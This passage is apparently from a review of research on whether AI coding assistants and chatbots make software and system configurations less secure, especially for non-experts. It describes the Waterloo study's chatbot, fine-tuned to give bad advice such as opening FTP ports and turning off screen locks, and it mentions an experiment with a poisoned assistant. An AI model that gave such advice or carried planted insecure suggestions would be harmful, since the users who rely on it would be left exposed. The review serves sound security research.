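They asked whether the assistant made things worse by more than a set margin, which is how medical trials often test for side effects. The claim they tested was

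$$\text{bugs per line}_{\text{assisted}} < 1.10 \times \text{bugs per line}_{\text{control}}$$

For severe bugs in functions that compiled, the data supported the claim (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the basic tests, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), although the assisted group's average was 22% lower.

Counting bugs per line matters because assisted students wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines compared with 248 for unassisted students. Assisted students had 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, compared with 2.09 for unassisted students. This difference is also small, but it is in the opposite direction from the per-line difference.

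The results of the two experiments differ less than their abstracts suggest. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm on their one C task, though the assistant was poor at that task and often replied in JavaScript. C programmers must manage memory by hand, which people and models both do badly. In *Lost at C*, students wrote 60% of the assisted group's code, and that code contained 63% of the group's bugs, so the model's lines were about as buggy as the students' own. With encryption, by contrast, security can depend on one choice of library or cipher, and a person who searches the web for one may find a warning that the assistant leaves out.

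The assistants and time limits also differed. The New York students had two weeks, and a smaller model called code-cushman-001 gave them short suggestions as they typed. The Stanford participants had two hours for everything and could request a whole answer. Copying a complete answer under time pressure is much closer to how a non-expert uses a chatbot to write a firewall rule.

In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), Sandoval stresses that both groups wrote plenty of bugs and that "no worse than control" does not mean safe. He adds that the result could reverse for server-side web code, where injection and login flaws dominate. *Lost at C* didn't report how secure the students thought their programs were, so it can't be used to check the Stanford finding about confidence.

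### Later experiments with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Stanford experiment with a current model. Two larger or more professional studies published in 2026 come closest, but both used assistants that are now well behind the best.

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build the login and link-saving parts of a small web app. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers checked each working app for five common flaws and gave a point for each one avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version. Both AI groups scored higher, the reverse of the Stanford result, but the differences were not statistically significant.

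The averages don't show that insecure password storage was much less common with Gemini, at 19% of apps compared with 40% without AI. Cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send commands, was possible in about 95% of apps in every group, and hardly any participant mentioned trying to prevent it. Gemini may have helped most with flaws that developers already knew to ask about.

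On a seven-point scale, the developers rated the security of their work at an average of 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The ratings were nearly equal, and the developers were overconfident in all three cases, since their apps avoided only about two flaws in five on average.

The other study is closer to configuration. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one without. One task was to set up a TLS connection to a server, deciding which protocol versions to accept and how to check the server's identity. The other was to let an app read a user's Gmail data through Google's login system. The researchers told participants that their work would be assessed for security.

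Copilot raised the share of Gmail solutions that worked from 45% to 91% but made almost no difference to security, and no solution in either condition was fully secure. Every TLS connection worked, but none checked that the name on the server's certificate matched the server, so an impostor with a valid certificate for another site could have intercepted the traffic. Because every solution failed by this standard, the study had little ability to detect any harm from Copilot.

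Few participants realised that they had failed. In 8 of 44 cases without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it, counting both tasks, developers disagreed that their solution was secure. This difference is in the same direction as the Stanford finding, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of Copilot on these ratings.

Only two participants deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert, but it wrote a connection that trusted every certificate, with a note to replace that part before real use. It fixed the problem when he asked it to double-check. The other asked for a security review of his finished Gmail code and received several sensible recommendations, but left without applying them.

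Jost and colleagues describe two smaller experiments. In one, by Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 25 students and professionals took part, and their answers to harder problems were more secure with Copilot, which made no difference on easier ones. In the other, by Oh and colleagues, 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when their assistant had been poisoned, or tampered with so that it suggested insecure code. An assistant's effect on security therefore probably depends heavily on how good its suggestions are for the task, and a result from 2022 can't establish whether today's assistants do more harm than good.

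### How much applies to non-experts and configurations

All of these participants could program, and nearly all of the tasks involved code. A firewall rule is much shorter than a program, and a non-expert is more likely to paste it in whole. The Stanford participants who heavily rewrote the assistant's output tended to give more secure answers, but someone who can't read a firewall rule can hardly rewrite it.

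Non-experts may be as wary as professionals but unable to act on their concerns. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, including some who can't code at all. Awareness of the risks was broadly similar across experience levels, but the ability to evaluate and check the output depended on experience. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that assistants shift engineers' thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. Non-experts can't do much of that review, and some people follow advice they distrust.

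Some evidence points in the other direction. Among Jost and colleagues' participants with no security experience, the average score was 1.80 without AI and 2.68 with paid Gemini. This is weak evidence, because each group had only about 20 people and the researchers had not set out to test this comparison. But an assistant may plausibly help most when the user's own attempt would have been worse.

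Non-experts almost certainly share this basic overconfidence. Professionals who knew that researchers would examine the security of their work overrated it with and without AI, and there is no reason to expect better from someone whose only test is whether the login works. Whether the assistant itself adds to the overconfidence is much less certain. The assisted group was more confident in all three experiments that measured confidence, but each difference was either small or not statistically tested, and none of the experiments used a current model. Modern assistants also explain their answers, which the Stanford one did not, and explanations may raise trust as easily as they correct it. Twelve of Jost and colleagues' participants said they trusted Gemini because it explained things well.

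These experiments also compare people doing the same task with and without an assistant. Without one, many non-experts would realistically deploy nothing or pay somebody who knows how. An assistant could therefore increase the number of exposed systems even if it made each configuration slightly safer. Deng and colleagues rated about two-thirds of the flaws they found in vibe-coded apps as high or critical severity, and many of those apps might not have existed without an AI to write them.

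## The Waterloo experiment: non-specialists who set up a laptop on a chatbot's advice

The Stanford experiment and its successors tested people who could program. In a study published in October 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada instead asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up security on a Windows laptop. Their only source of help was a chatbot that the researchers had secretly trained to give bad advice on some of the tasks.

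### Five tasks and two chatbots

The participants included a nurse, a cashier, a currency trader, several students, and four people who wrote software for a living. Five had not used an AI chatbot in the past month, and two had used one more than 50 times.

The researchers told participants that a company had hired them to work from home and sent them a new laptop that hadn't been set up, along with a chatbot trained in security. The "laptop" was a virtual machine, a full copy of Windows running inside another computer, with no access to the web. Participants had to set a password, configure the firewall, choose antivirus software, and decide whether to encrypt the drive and how soon the screen should lock. They judged for themselves when each task was finished, then rated the trustworthiness of the chatbot's instructions from 1 to 5. They believed the study was about how useful the chatbot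 was.

Everyone had a chatbot that gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers replaced it with a version they had fine-tuned (trained further on chosen examples) to give bad advice. They used five task orders, so each task came with sound advice for some participants and bad advice for others. Software logged what participants did on the machine, which let the researchers compare people's actions with their ratings.

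Eight participants reportedly carried out all the bad advice and four carried out some of it. That conflicts with the researchers' finding that people followed bad advice in 16 of 30 tasks. Each participant had two such tasks, so those eight alone would account for all 16. The counts would agree if four people followed the advice both times and eight followed it once. Either way, 12 of the 15 participants followed at least some of it.

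Ratings of the bad advice varied a lot by subject. Two of the 30 ratings are missing from the researchers' table.

| Task | Bad advice | Trusted it | Distrusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | Run at least two antivirus programs | 4 | 2 |
| Firewall | Open ports, including 20 and 21 | 3 | 3 |
| Password | Use a short word or name | 2 | 3 |
| Encryption | Leave the drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
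| Screen lock | Turn it off | 1 | 5 |

### The firewall task

This firewall was best left almost entirely at its default settings. Microsoft's *Windows Firewall overview* explains that it is on by default and blocks all incoming traffic the computer didn't ask for, unless a rule allows it. Microsoft's *Firewall and network protection in the Windows Security app* adds that most people won't want to deal with individual rules, and that a wrong change can make the system more vulnerable.

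The sound chatbot told one participant that the default firewall settings should be fine for most users. The participant found this unhelpful because it didn't explain how to set the firewall up. The task had asked for a firewall that was "setup, configured, and running", so advice to keep the defaults probably looked like a failure to answer. Four of the eight people who reported on this task with the sound chatbot said they had not completed it.

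When some participants pressed the sound chatbot for specific rules, it gave instructions with example ports, such as 443 and 8080, and they copied the examples. Web servers use these ports, but a new work laptop normally has no reason to accept connections on either. The researchers judged some of the resulting rules to be security risks. One participant, a software engineer, was right to be suspicious but had no way to check. He said "it honestly felt like the requests were leaving me open".

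The chatbot had also reminded people to "review and adjust these settings regularly". The researchers report no sign that this changed anything, but they couldn't measure its effect without a comparison group that didn't get the reminder. The reminder didn't name the port or explain what could go wrong, so someone who couldn't judge the rule when they made it would be no better able to judge it a month later.

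Six people did the firewall task with the bad chatbot. One of those who trusted it liked the "added rules and extra protocol stuff", which seemed secure and suitable for a company. This person apparently found the longer, wrong answer more professional than another participant found the short, correct one.

Another of the six, a student, disliked AI and gave the chatbot the lowest possible trust rating, but opened ports 20 and 21 after asking it one question. These ports are used by FTP, a file-transfer protocol from 1971 that in its basic form sends passwords unencrypted. An open port is harmless when no program is listening on it, but Microsoft's *Risks of Allowing Apps Through Windows Firewall* rates opening a port as riskier than allowing a particular app, because the port stays open until somebody closes it. The researchers write in one passage that the student did not complete the task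 because of distrust of AI, but in another they list the student among those who followed the bad advice. The student may have opened the ports and still considered the task unfinished.

### Following advice without trusting it

Researchers distinguish trust, an attitude towards an adviser, from reliance, the act of following its advice. Lee and See argued in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, that trust guides reliance when people can't fully understand a system. Other things guide reliance too. Raees and Papangelis point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that someone may have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

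One Waterloo participant had never configured a firewall and followed the chatbot's instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". Another repeatedly asked for help making a secure password, got only suggestions such as "hope" and "light", and complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its advice. This person's final password combined the name of someone they knew with their pet's name. Some participants said they followed advice they doubted because they didn't know what else to do.

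Overall, people also followed the bad advice more often than they trusted it. They trusted it in 11 of the 28 rated tasks and followed it in 16 of 30. The real gap may be wider, because when someone gave a middling rating of 3, the researchers used that person's comments and actions to decide whether to count them as trusting. A participant who doubted the advice but followed it could therefore be counted as trusting it. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns against inferring attitudes from behaviour in this way, or behaviour from questionnaires, because both inferences are unreliable.

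Following an adviser who knows more than you do is often sensible. In the pilot for *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), people fixing security flaws in database software said they relied on an AI assistant because they understood little about the systems. They passed 50% of the security tests with it and 44% without it. People in the Waterloo experiment had the same reason to follow the chatbot, even when it was wrong. Making them more suspicious would not have helped much unless they also learned of a safer alternative.

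### What participants were able to check

Participants caught bad advice most often on subjects they already understood. Five of the six who were told to turn off the screen lock distrusted the advice, and apparently only one person turned it off. Most also recognized the advice to leave the drive unencrypted as bad. This required no technical knowledge, because anyone can picture a stranger reading customer files on an unlocked laptop.

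Participants had a harder time spotting the error in the advice to run two antivirus programs. Two programs that scan in real time can interfere with each other, but to a newcomer two sound safer than one. One participant called the advice "a smart move". Most who objected did so because they had already learned that a computer should run only one.

Everybody uses passwords, and the researchers had expected people to spot the bad advice about them easily, but most of those who received it chose weak ones. The chatbot had justified its advice by saying that requiring long passwords is an outdated practice. The researchers suggest that people saw this as just another password rule because they were used to every website having a different one. Everyday experience of a subject may therefore protect people only if it also gives them a reason to object.

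Participants also judged the security advice by whether the chatbot's directions through the Windows menus were correct. In a three-person pilot, wrong directions had made people distrust everything else, so the researchers gave the models extra training on the layout of Windows before the main study. In that study, one participant's trust rose from 2 to 3 on the screen-lock task, apparently because the directions to the setting were accurate, even though the advice was to turn the lock off. Another, who gave the bad chatbot the top rating on both tasks, remarked that its Windows 10 options matched what was on the screen. A third received bad firewall advice but stopped trusting the chatbot for a different reason, after looking for the Windows firewall settings inside an antivirus program and not finding them.

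Directions are the only part of the advice that a non-expert can test immediately, and people respond strongly to such feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had psychology students answer science and logic questions and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. In one experiment, the adviser used the last conversation to argue against an answer the student had confidently got right. Among students who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, the adviser persuaded 67% if it had been right all four times and 21% if it had been wrong all four times. Among students who got no feedback, it persuaded 38% and 48% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

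Nobody told the Waterloo participants whether their settings were safe. They got feedback only on the menus, much as the owner of a new server learns only that the SSH login works.

### How much depends on the staging

The study had 15 participants and five or six ratings for each piece of bad advice, so the percentages mean very little. A power cut and technical faults destroyed three people's activity logs, so the researchers relied on questionnaires and comments for them. The participants knew they were being watched and the laptop wasn't theirs, so they may have felt obliged to finish, or cared less about the result than they would at home. One said they trusted the chatbot because they had been told to use it.

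The lack of web access matters most for the finding about compliance, because participants said they knew no alternative and the researchers had removed the obvious one. At home, some would have searched for "ports 20 and 21" and perhaps stopped following the chatbot's advice. Others probably wouldn't have searched, since participants in the Stanford experiment could use the web and many still submitted insecure answers.

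The chatbot was a small model, and most current models probably wouldn't tell anyone to turn off a screen lock. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, tested five models on 270 requests for advice from real users. GPT 5.5 gave good enough answers to 98% of them, while Llama 4, which anyone can download, did so for 47%. For *HelpBench* (2026), Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues scored 18 models on questions adapted from Reddit posts. The average score was 82% overall and 81% for questions about security tools such as antivirus software and firewalls, but one answer in ten scored below 65%. The Waterloo results are therefore evidence about what people do when the advice is bad, not about how often ordinary users end up with bad settings.

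Larger experiments support two of the observations. The first is that people fail to notice a bad adviser on unfamiliar ground. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, with 128 students and a large commercial model, each student's final question was one they felt unsure about. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of students, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. This also makes it less likely that the three sound tasks at the start of the Waterloo experiment lulled people into complying. The students rated the bad adviser as wrong more often but followed it just as readily, showing the same gap between opinion and action.

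The second is that people act on AI advice even when they are free to do nothing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people across five experiments about obscure visual details in films and gave them deliberately wrong AI advice. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment, which charged them for wrong answers but not for declining, the figures were 41% and 8%. Nobody had told these people to finish a task, so the pressure to complete the set-up can't fully explain what happened at Waterloo. However, answering a film question is very different from configuring a firewall, and both of these larger studies also used staged advice.

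The effect of correct menu directions has no such support. The evidence for it comes from a handful of people, so it needs a proper test, which would be easy to run by varying the directions and the security advice separately.

The risky rules on ports 443 and 8080 came from the chatbot that was supposed to be sound, not from the staged advice. A stronger model would probably offer fewer careless examples, or prompt users to say what the laptop was for before suggesting any rule. But users would still find it hard to tell whether a port number in the answer was an example or a recommendation.

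## Cloud templates written by models compared with templates written by people

The Stanford and Waterloo experiments tested a few dozen people, with assistants much weaker than today's. Benchmarks need no human participants, so researchers can test newer models on hundreds of requests. But most benchmarks of AI-written cloud templates count only the models' mistakes, so a reader can't tell whether eight mistakes per template is more or fewer than a person would make. In August 2026, Shaw tried to make that comparison by running the same scanners on templates written by models and by people.

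### How GenIaC-SecBench works

Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, has 100 plain-language requests for cloud infrastructure. Sixty are simple, such as a single storage bucket, and 40 describe whole systems with networks, databases and monitoring. Shaw tested nine models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and repeated two of them with different reasoning settings, for 12 set-ups in total.

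Each model got a standing instruction to act as a senior cloud engineer and return production-ready code with no commentary. The instruction didn't mention security. Because it ruled out commentary, the benchmark doesn't measure whether the models would have warned the user outside the code.

This produced 1,196 templates instead of the full 1,200 because some answers ran past the length limit. Most (836) were Terraform files, and the rest were for AWS's CloudFormation, Microsoft's ARM, or Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Three policy scanners from different vendors, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, reported 38,803 findings in them. Shaw then ran the same scanners on 634 templates that people had published in three public repositories.

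The main measure is the density of findings:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{findings from all three scanners}}{\text{declared resources}}$$

A declared resource is one item that the template creates, such as a bucket, a server or a firewall. The "acme-reports" template in the first section declares one, a bucket with no access logging, no copy of its data in a second region and no event notifications. Checkov has a rule against each omission, and all three rules appear among the findings in *GenIaC SecBench*, the benchmark's published dataset. The bucket's density is therefore at least 3, although none of the omissions would give a stranger access.

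### Why templates must be matched by size

Density falls steeply as templates grow. The human files averaged 4.51 findings per resource when they declared one resource and 1.10 when they declared 20 or more. Shaw doesn't explain the fall. One likely reason is that Terraform treats a bucket's logging and versioning settings as separate resources, so adding one both removes a finding and raises the resource count. Large templates also contain many small parts, such as network routes, that few rules cover.

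The average across all the human files was 2.66. Suppose one model writes only single-resource templates and does exactly as well as people do on files of that size. Suppose another writes only very large templates and has 40% more findings per resource than people have in theirs. Comparing both models with the overall human average gives

$$\frac{4.51}{2.66} \approx 1.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{1.4 \times 1.10}{2.66} \approx 0.58$$

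The first model is as good as people but looks 70% worse, and the second is worse than people but looks 42% better. Shaw's data could easily produce this error, because the models' templates declared about 3 resources for simple requests and about 50 for complex ones, while the human templates averaged 5.3. Shaw therefore compared each generated template only with human templates of similar size.

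### Three and a half times as many findings

After matching, the models had 3.5 times as many findings per resource as people. All 12 set-ups fell between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human rate. The gap depended on how many resources a template declared:

| Declared resources | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 20+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model rate divided by human rate | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

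Shaw describes the ratio as falling steadily with size, but it rises from 1.8 to 2.3 in the fifth group. The ratio of 1.4 for the largest templates is not statistically significant (p = 0.058). The table supports the simpler claim that the gap is much wider for single resources than for any other group.

Single resources, such as a bucket for storing files, are also what non-experts are most likely to request. Someone who needs a system with 50 parts probably has a colleague who will read the result. Shaw points out that five lines defining a bucket look obviously correct, so even professionals tend to review them least. A non-expert might paste in several such snippets over a few months without anyone looking at them together.

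The figure of 4.9 may be too high, though, because the program that counted resources seems to have missed many of them. It found an average of 0.90 resources in the models' CloudFormation templates, but a valid CloudFormation template must declare at least one. The Kubernetes average was 1.15, while the human files in comparable formats averaged about seven. If the program counted only one resource in a template that had ten, it would put the template in the single-resource group with ten times its true density.

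Shaw warns against comparing densities between formats for this reason. But the matched results cover 999 templates, and there were only 956 Terraform and ARM templates in total, so the matched results must include some of the affected templates.

In the Terraform files, where the counting was most reliable, models still averaged more findings per resource than people did (4.60 against 2.75, a ratio of 1.7 before any matching). The models' files were about ten times as large on average, which normally lowers density, so matching would probably widen the gap. Models almost certainly do worse than the people who wrote these files, but the 3.5 figure is less reliable than the narrow range across set-ups suggests.

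A few extreme templates also raise the averages considerably. On simple requests, the set-ups that produced enough readable output to measure averaged 8.4 to 12.3 findings per resource, but their medians were 3.0 to 6.9.

### What reasoning modes changed

Some models can reason before they answer, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 had about 13% fewer findings per resource on simple requests with extended thinking turned on. Just telling the model to think step by step made almost no difference (1.3%). GPT-5 improved by 10% at its highest reasoning effort, but that could have been chance. No reasoning setting made a significant difference on complex requests.

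A 13% cut would lower a ratio of 3.5 to about 3.0. The model did little extended thinking, using a median of 29 tokens (fragments of words) for a simple request and 151 for a complex one. Shaw suggests that models may recall cloud templates rather than reason them out. Anthropic's service also requires a higher temperature when extended thinking is on, so Shaw couldn't separate the effects of the two settings.

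### Most of the prompts asked for a particular level of security

In the first version of the paper, Shaw wrote that the prompts described only what the infrastructure should do. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, checked the published files and found that this was wrong. Shaw confirmed the mistake and sorted the prompts again. Of the 100 prompts, 52 asked for an insecure state (such as a server with an open SSH port), 33 asked for a protective one (such as a private bucket), and 15 described only function.

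When a prompt asks for an open port and the model opens one, the resulting finding is weak evidence of what the model would do by default. But non-experts do ask for open ports, often without realising that "open" may mean open to the whole internet, so the 52 insecure prompts are still a fair test of whether a model goes along with a risky request.

Chauhan sorted the prompts independently, and the two versions agreed on 75 of them. Most of the disagreements concerned complex prompts that asked for protection in one place and exposure in another. (Human experts struggle with such judgements too, and three practitioners who reviewed a sample barely agreed on which prompts posed a real security decision.) The choice of sorting has a large effect on the results:

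| The prompt asked for | Prompts (Shaw) | Ratio to human rate (Shaw) | Prompts (Chauhan) | Ratio to human rate (Chauhan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 52 | 3.72 | 49 | 3.73 |
| A protective state | 33 | 2.39 | 41 | 3.38 |
| Function alone | 15 | 4.01 | 10 | 2.50 |

The overall gap doesn't depend on the insecure prompts. Without them, every set-up still had at least 2.4 times the human rate under either sorting, and the ratio for single resources rose from 4.9 to 5.45. But only the last row could show what models do when nobody mentions security. That row is based on 149 templates in one sorting and 103 in the other, across 12 set-ups. These numbers are consistent with a default rate anywhere from 2.5 to 4 times the human one.

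The protective prompts didn't close the gap either. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) also found that detailed security instructions alone were not enough.

Other alarming results have the same weakness. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, only 7% of the scripts were secure, but the tasks invited insecure answers. A task might request an obsolete method of protecting passwords, for example, so the 7% measures how readily the models followed requests for insecure scripts as much as their ability to write secure ones.

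### How serious the findings are

Findings range from missing logs to open databases. Trivy and KICS assign each finding a severity, and of the 24,786 they reported in Shaw's generated templates, 18% were high or critical and half were low or informational. Shaw doesn't compare the severity of findings in generated and human-written templates, so the extra findings could be mostly missing logs or could include many open ports.

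Repeated findings also inflate the counts. In one of Claude Opus 4.6's complex templates, KICS reported at least ten times that network rules left Windows remote desktop open to everyone, and Checkov separately reported the same kind of hole. Ten findings may therefore come from one mistake, though the repetition doesn't necessarily bias the ratio, because Shaw treated the human files in the same way.

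Many of the templates would not have worked at all, since only 27% to 35% of those from the leading models passed a format check. Shaw's density includes the templates that failed, whereas Ren's false security confidence rate would leave them out.

In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Mitsubishi Electric gave 458 requests to 11 mostly small models. They returned any error messages to the models and allowed up to five attempts, which is closer to normal use than giving models no chance to correct their errors. Several recent models wrote valid templates for 80% to 90% of even the harder requests, but Checkov still found roughly 5 to 15 violations per template. About 70% of the violations were low or informational in severity, 30% were medium or high, and none were critical.

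Newer models did not have fewer violations. GPT-5-mini's templates had 3,925, compared with 3,056 for the older GPT-4o-mini, apparently because they included more resources. High-severity violations were nearly equal, with 343 for GPT-5-mini and 348 for GPT-4o-mini. The newer model therefore looks clearly worse by total count, although most of the additional violations were less serious ones in longer templates.

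Hase and colleagues didn't compare the models with people, but they could have. Each request in their set comes with a reference template, which they used to check whether the models had included the right parts. Running Checkov on those references would have given a baseline for the same tasks.

Pass rates can also mislead in the opposite direction. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, and scanned templates that had already passed a real deployment on AWS. On average the templates satisfied 75.3% of the Checkov rules, which sounds respectable. Yet among templates to which any rule applied, only 8.4% satisfied all of them. These figures fit together, because small chances of failure add up. If a template faces nine independent rules and has a 75.3% chance of passing each, its chance of passing them all is

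$$0.753^{9} \approx 0.08$$

### Passwords that many users share

Scanner counts can also understate a problem, as they do with passwords in generated templates. In an early example from 2024, Trail of Bits posed as a newcomer who wanted a Windows machine on Microsoft's cloud. ChatGPT and Claude both responded with hard-coded passwords, and only Claude added a reminder to change the password.

The firm then asked for better passwords. ChatGPT made up a list that looked random but wasn't. A language model produces likely text, so it may well give the next person similar passwords. Claude first gave a sound answer, but made up passwords when the firm rephrased the question. When the firm asked for a program to generate passwords, both models used a Python module that is unsuitable for secrets.

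Models from early 2026 still made up passwords. In *Vibe Password Generation*, the security company Irregular reports that it asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got the same one 18 times. An attacker who tried only that password against users who had accepted the model's answer would succeed about a third of the time. Password checkers rated a password from the same model as excellent and estimated that cracking it would take around 2^100 guesses.

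Irregular also found made-up passwords in database settings that coding agents had written without the user mentioning a password. The agents often ran a proper random generator instead, but small changes in wording could change which they did. A scanner might report such a password as a hard-coded secret without detecting that other users had received the same one.

### Smaller gaps in other comparisons with people

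In *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with Shaw's prompts by describing only what the software setup should do. They asked 16 models to write steps for Ansible, a tool that sets up software on servers. The steps had to install Tomcat, a web server for Java programs, and its management tool. The researchers used a security score from 0 to 1 to compare the results with 119 published sets of Ansible steps for the same software.

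The models averaged 0.604, and the people averaged about 0.638, as calculated from the published averages. Only one model, Perplexity's Sonar, beat the overall average. The gap is about 5%, in the same direction as Shaw's. The two measures use different scales, so this doesn't contradict a threefold gap in findings, but it makes a dramatic difference in security seem less likely. The comparison also covers only one task, with one answer per model, and the models were from 2024 and 2025.

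The templates written by people also did badly. Of the 119 human versions, 113 lacked the files where Tomcat's recommended security settings belong, and the best of the other six met 24% of a standard list of 21 settings. A model could therefore match a person's template and still leave a server poorly protected.

Agents working in real projects look even more like people, though on a measure of cost and upkeep, not security. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) paired 2,645 proposed changes involving AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub with human changes from the same projects, at most 90 days apart. About 10% of each group introduced one of six wasteful or fragile patterns, such as oversized servers or too many resources in one file.

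The closest measure of security here is how often a change broadened permissions. Of the agent-written changes that developers submitted under their own names, 14.2% broadened permissions, compared with 9.8% of human-written changes, but the uncertainty is too large to establish a difference. The figure was 9.5% for changes openly credited to an agent.

The gap may be smaller than in Shaw's benchmark because agents in these projects had existing code to imitate and often a developer to read the result. It could also be smaller because the human group contained some AI-written code. Barrak and colleagues counted a change as human if it carried no trace of an agent, and code pasted in from a chatbot may not leave one.

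All the measurements show that models routinely write templates that break security rules, that most of the violations are minor, and that the problem persists in newer models. The measurements differ on how much worse models are than people.

### Nobody has measured what a non-expert would have written

Shaw's human templates come from repositories of reference and production-style infrastructure. The people who wrote them were probably more skilled than a typical non-expert, but many of the files are teaching examples, which may omit protections for brevity. Shaw doesn't claim to know whether this makes the human baseline too strict or too lenient.

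Whether the baseline is fair depends on what the non-expert would have done without an assistant. Many would have copied a public template, and for them Shaw's comparison is about right and counts against the assistant. Someone who wrote a template from scratch might have done worse than both the public template and the assistant. Others would have used the cloud provider's website and kept defaults such as AWS's empty security group, which can be safer than a template from any source.

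Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment. They would give non-experts a set of requests that describe only what the system should do, have half use an AI assistant and half search the web, and ask everyone to deploy the result in a test account. The researchers should then try to break into each deployment, because a scan alone would count a missing log as heavily as an open database.

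## Whether asking for security, or repairing after a scan, makes a template safe

Someone who knows that generated templates often break security rules can ask the model for a secure one, or scan the result and have the model fix what the scanner reports. Vargas and colleagues tested both approaches on seven models in May 2026. They wrote each of 17 requests for AWS storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks at three levels of detail. The first didn't mention security. The second added general guidelines, such as encrypting data, blocking public access and using TLS. The third listed exact Checkov and Trivy rules and the settings each required.

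Each model answered every request ten times per level, giving up to 170 templates. The researchers scanned only those that Terraform's built-in check accepted, about 80% to 85% for the three large models. A template passed Trivy if it had no findings of medium severity or worse, and passed Checkov only if it broke no rules.

| Model | Passed Trivy: no mention of security | Trivy: general guidelines | Trivy: exact rules | Passed Checkov: no mention | Checkov: general guidelines | Checkov: exact rules |
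|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 105 | 124 of 134 | 0 | 4 | 31 of 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 of 106 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 of 146 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 146 |

The general guidelines accounted for most of the difference on Trivy, and a non-expert could plausibly write them after reading one good article. The third prompt requires listing the rules and the settings that satisfy them, and a person who can do that needs little help with security. But an assistant's maker could put such a list into its standing instructions, so users wouldn't need to know about it. Similar security instructions also reduced recurring flaws in Deng and colleagues' tests of vibe-coded apps.

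More detailed prompts didn't always help. GPT-5.4's templates passed Trivy half as often when the prompt gave the exact rules as when it gave the general guidelines, because the model attempted more elaborate encryption and logging, and Trivy couldn't resolve the references between the parts. Templates from four smaller models that people can run on their own machines hardly ever passed either scanner, whatever the prompt.

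Half of the requests also included an example of a secure configuration for the model to imitate. The example had almost no effect on security, but the large models copied its modular style by declaring variables without giving them values. As a result, fewer of their templates passed `terraform plan`, the command that works out what Terraform would build.

Simply asking for "secure" code achieves less. In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, where the tasks invited insecure answers, adding the word to prompts raised the share of secure scripts from 7% to 17% for ChatGPT and from 7% to 8% for Gemini. It had a larger effect on warnings. Insecure scripts without any warning fell from 75% to 44% for ChatGPT and from 56% to 34% for Gemini.

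### How the same templates scored 92.5% and 23.1%

With the exact rules in the prompt, 92.5% of Claude's 134 templates passed Trivy and 23.1% passed Checkov. Of the 134, 31 passed both scanners, 93 passed only Trivy, 10 failed both, and none passed only Checkov.

Much of the gap probably comes from different standards for passing. Vargas and colleagues ignored Trivy's low-severity findings but counted every Checkov rule equally. A template failed Checkov if it left a firewall rule without a written description, just as it did if it opened port 22 to everybody.

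Even with the most detailed prompt, models most often broke the rules on event notifications for buckets (583 failures), copying a bucket's data to a second region (534) and logging network traffic (229). None of these omissions gives an outsider access, and a small business may reasonably decide not to pay for a second copy of its files in another region.

The pass rates of 23.1% and 92.5% don't measure how many templates were dangerous or safe. The 17 requests, which six AI models had chosen by unanimous vote, covered a narrow range of services. Some requests were much harder than others. For a private network with two subnets and routing tables, Claude's templates passed Trivy three times out of eight and GPT-5.4's never did. A non-expert who sees "passed" or "failed" learns little without knowing which rules the scanner applied and how serious the failures were.

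### What models did with the error messages

Vargas and colleagues then gave each model the raw scanner output and asked once for a corrected template. Claude's pass rate on Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8% across all three prompt levels, and Gemini's from 0.5% to 10.0%. GPT-5.4 barely improved on Checkov, but its pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%.

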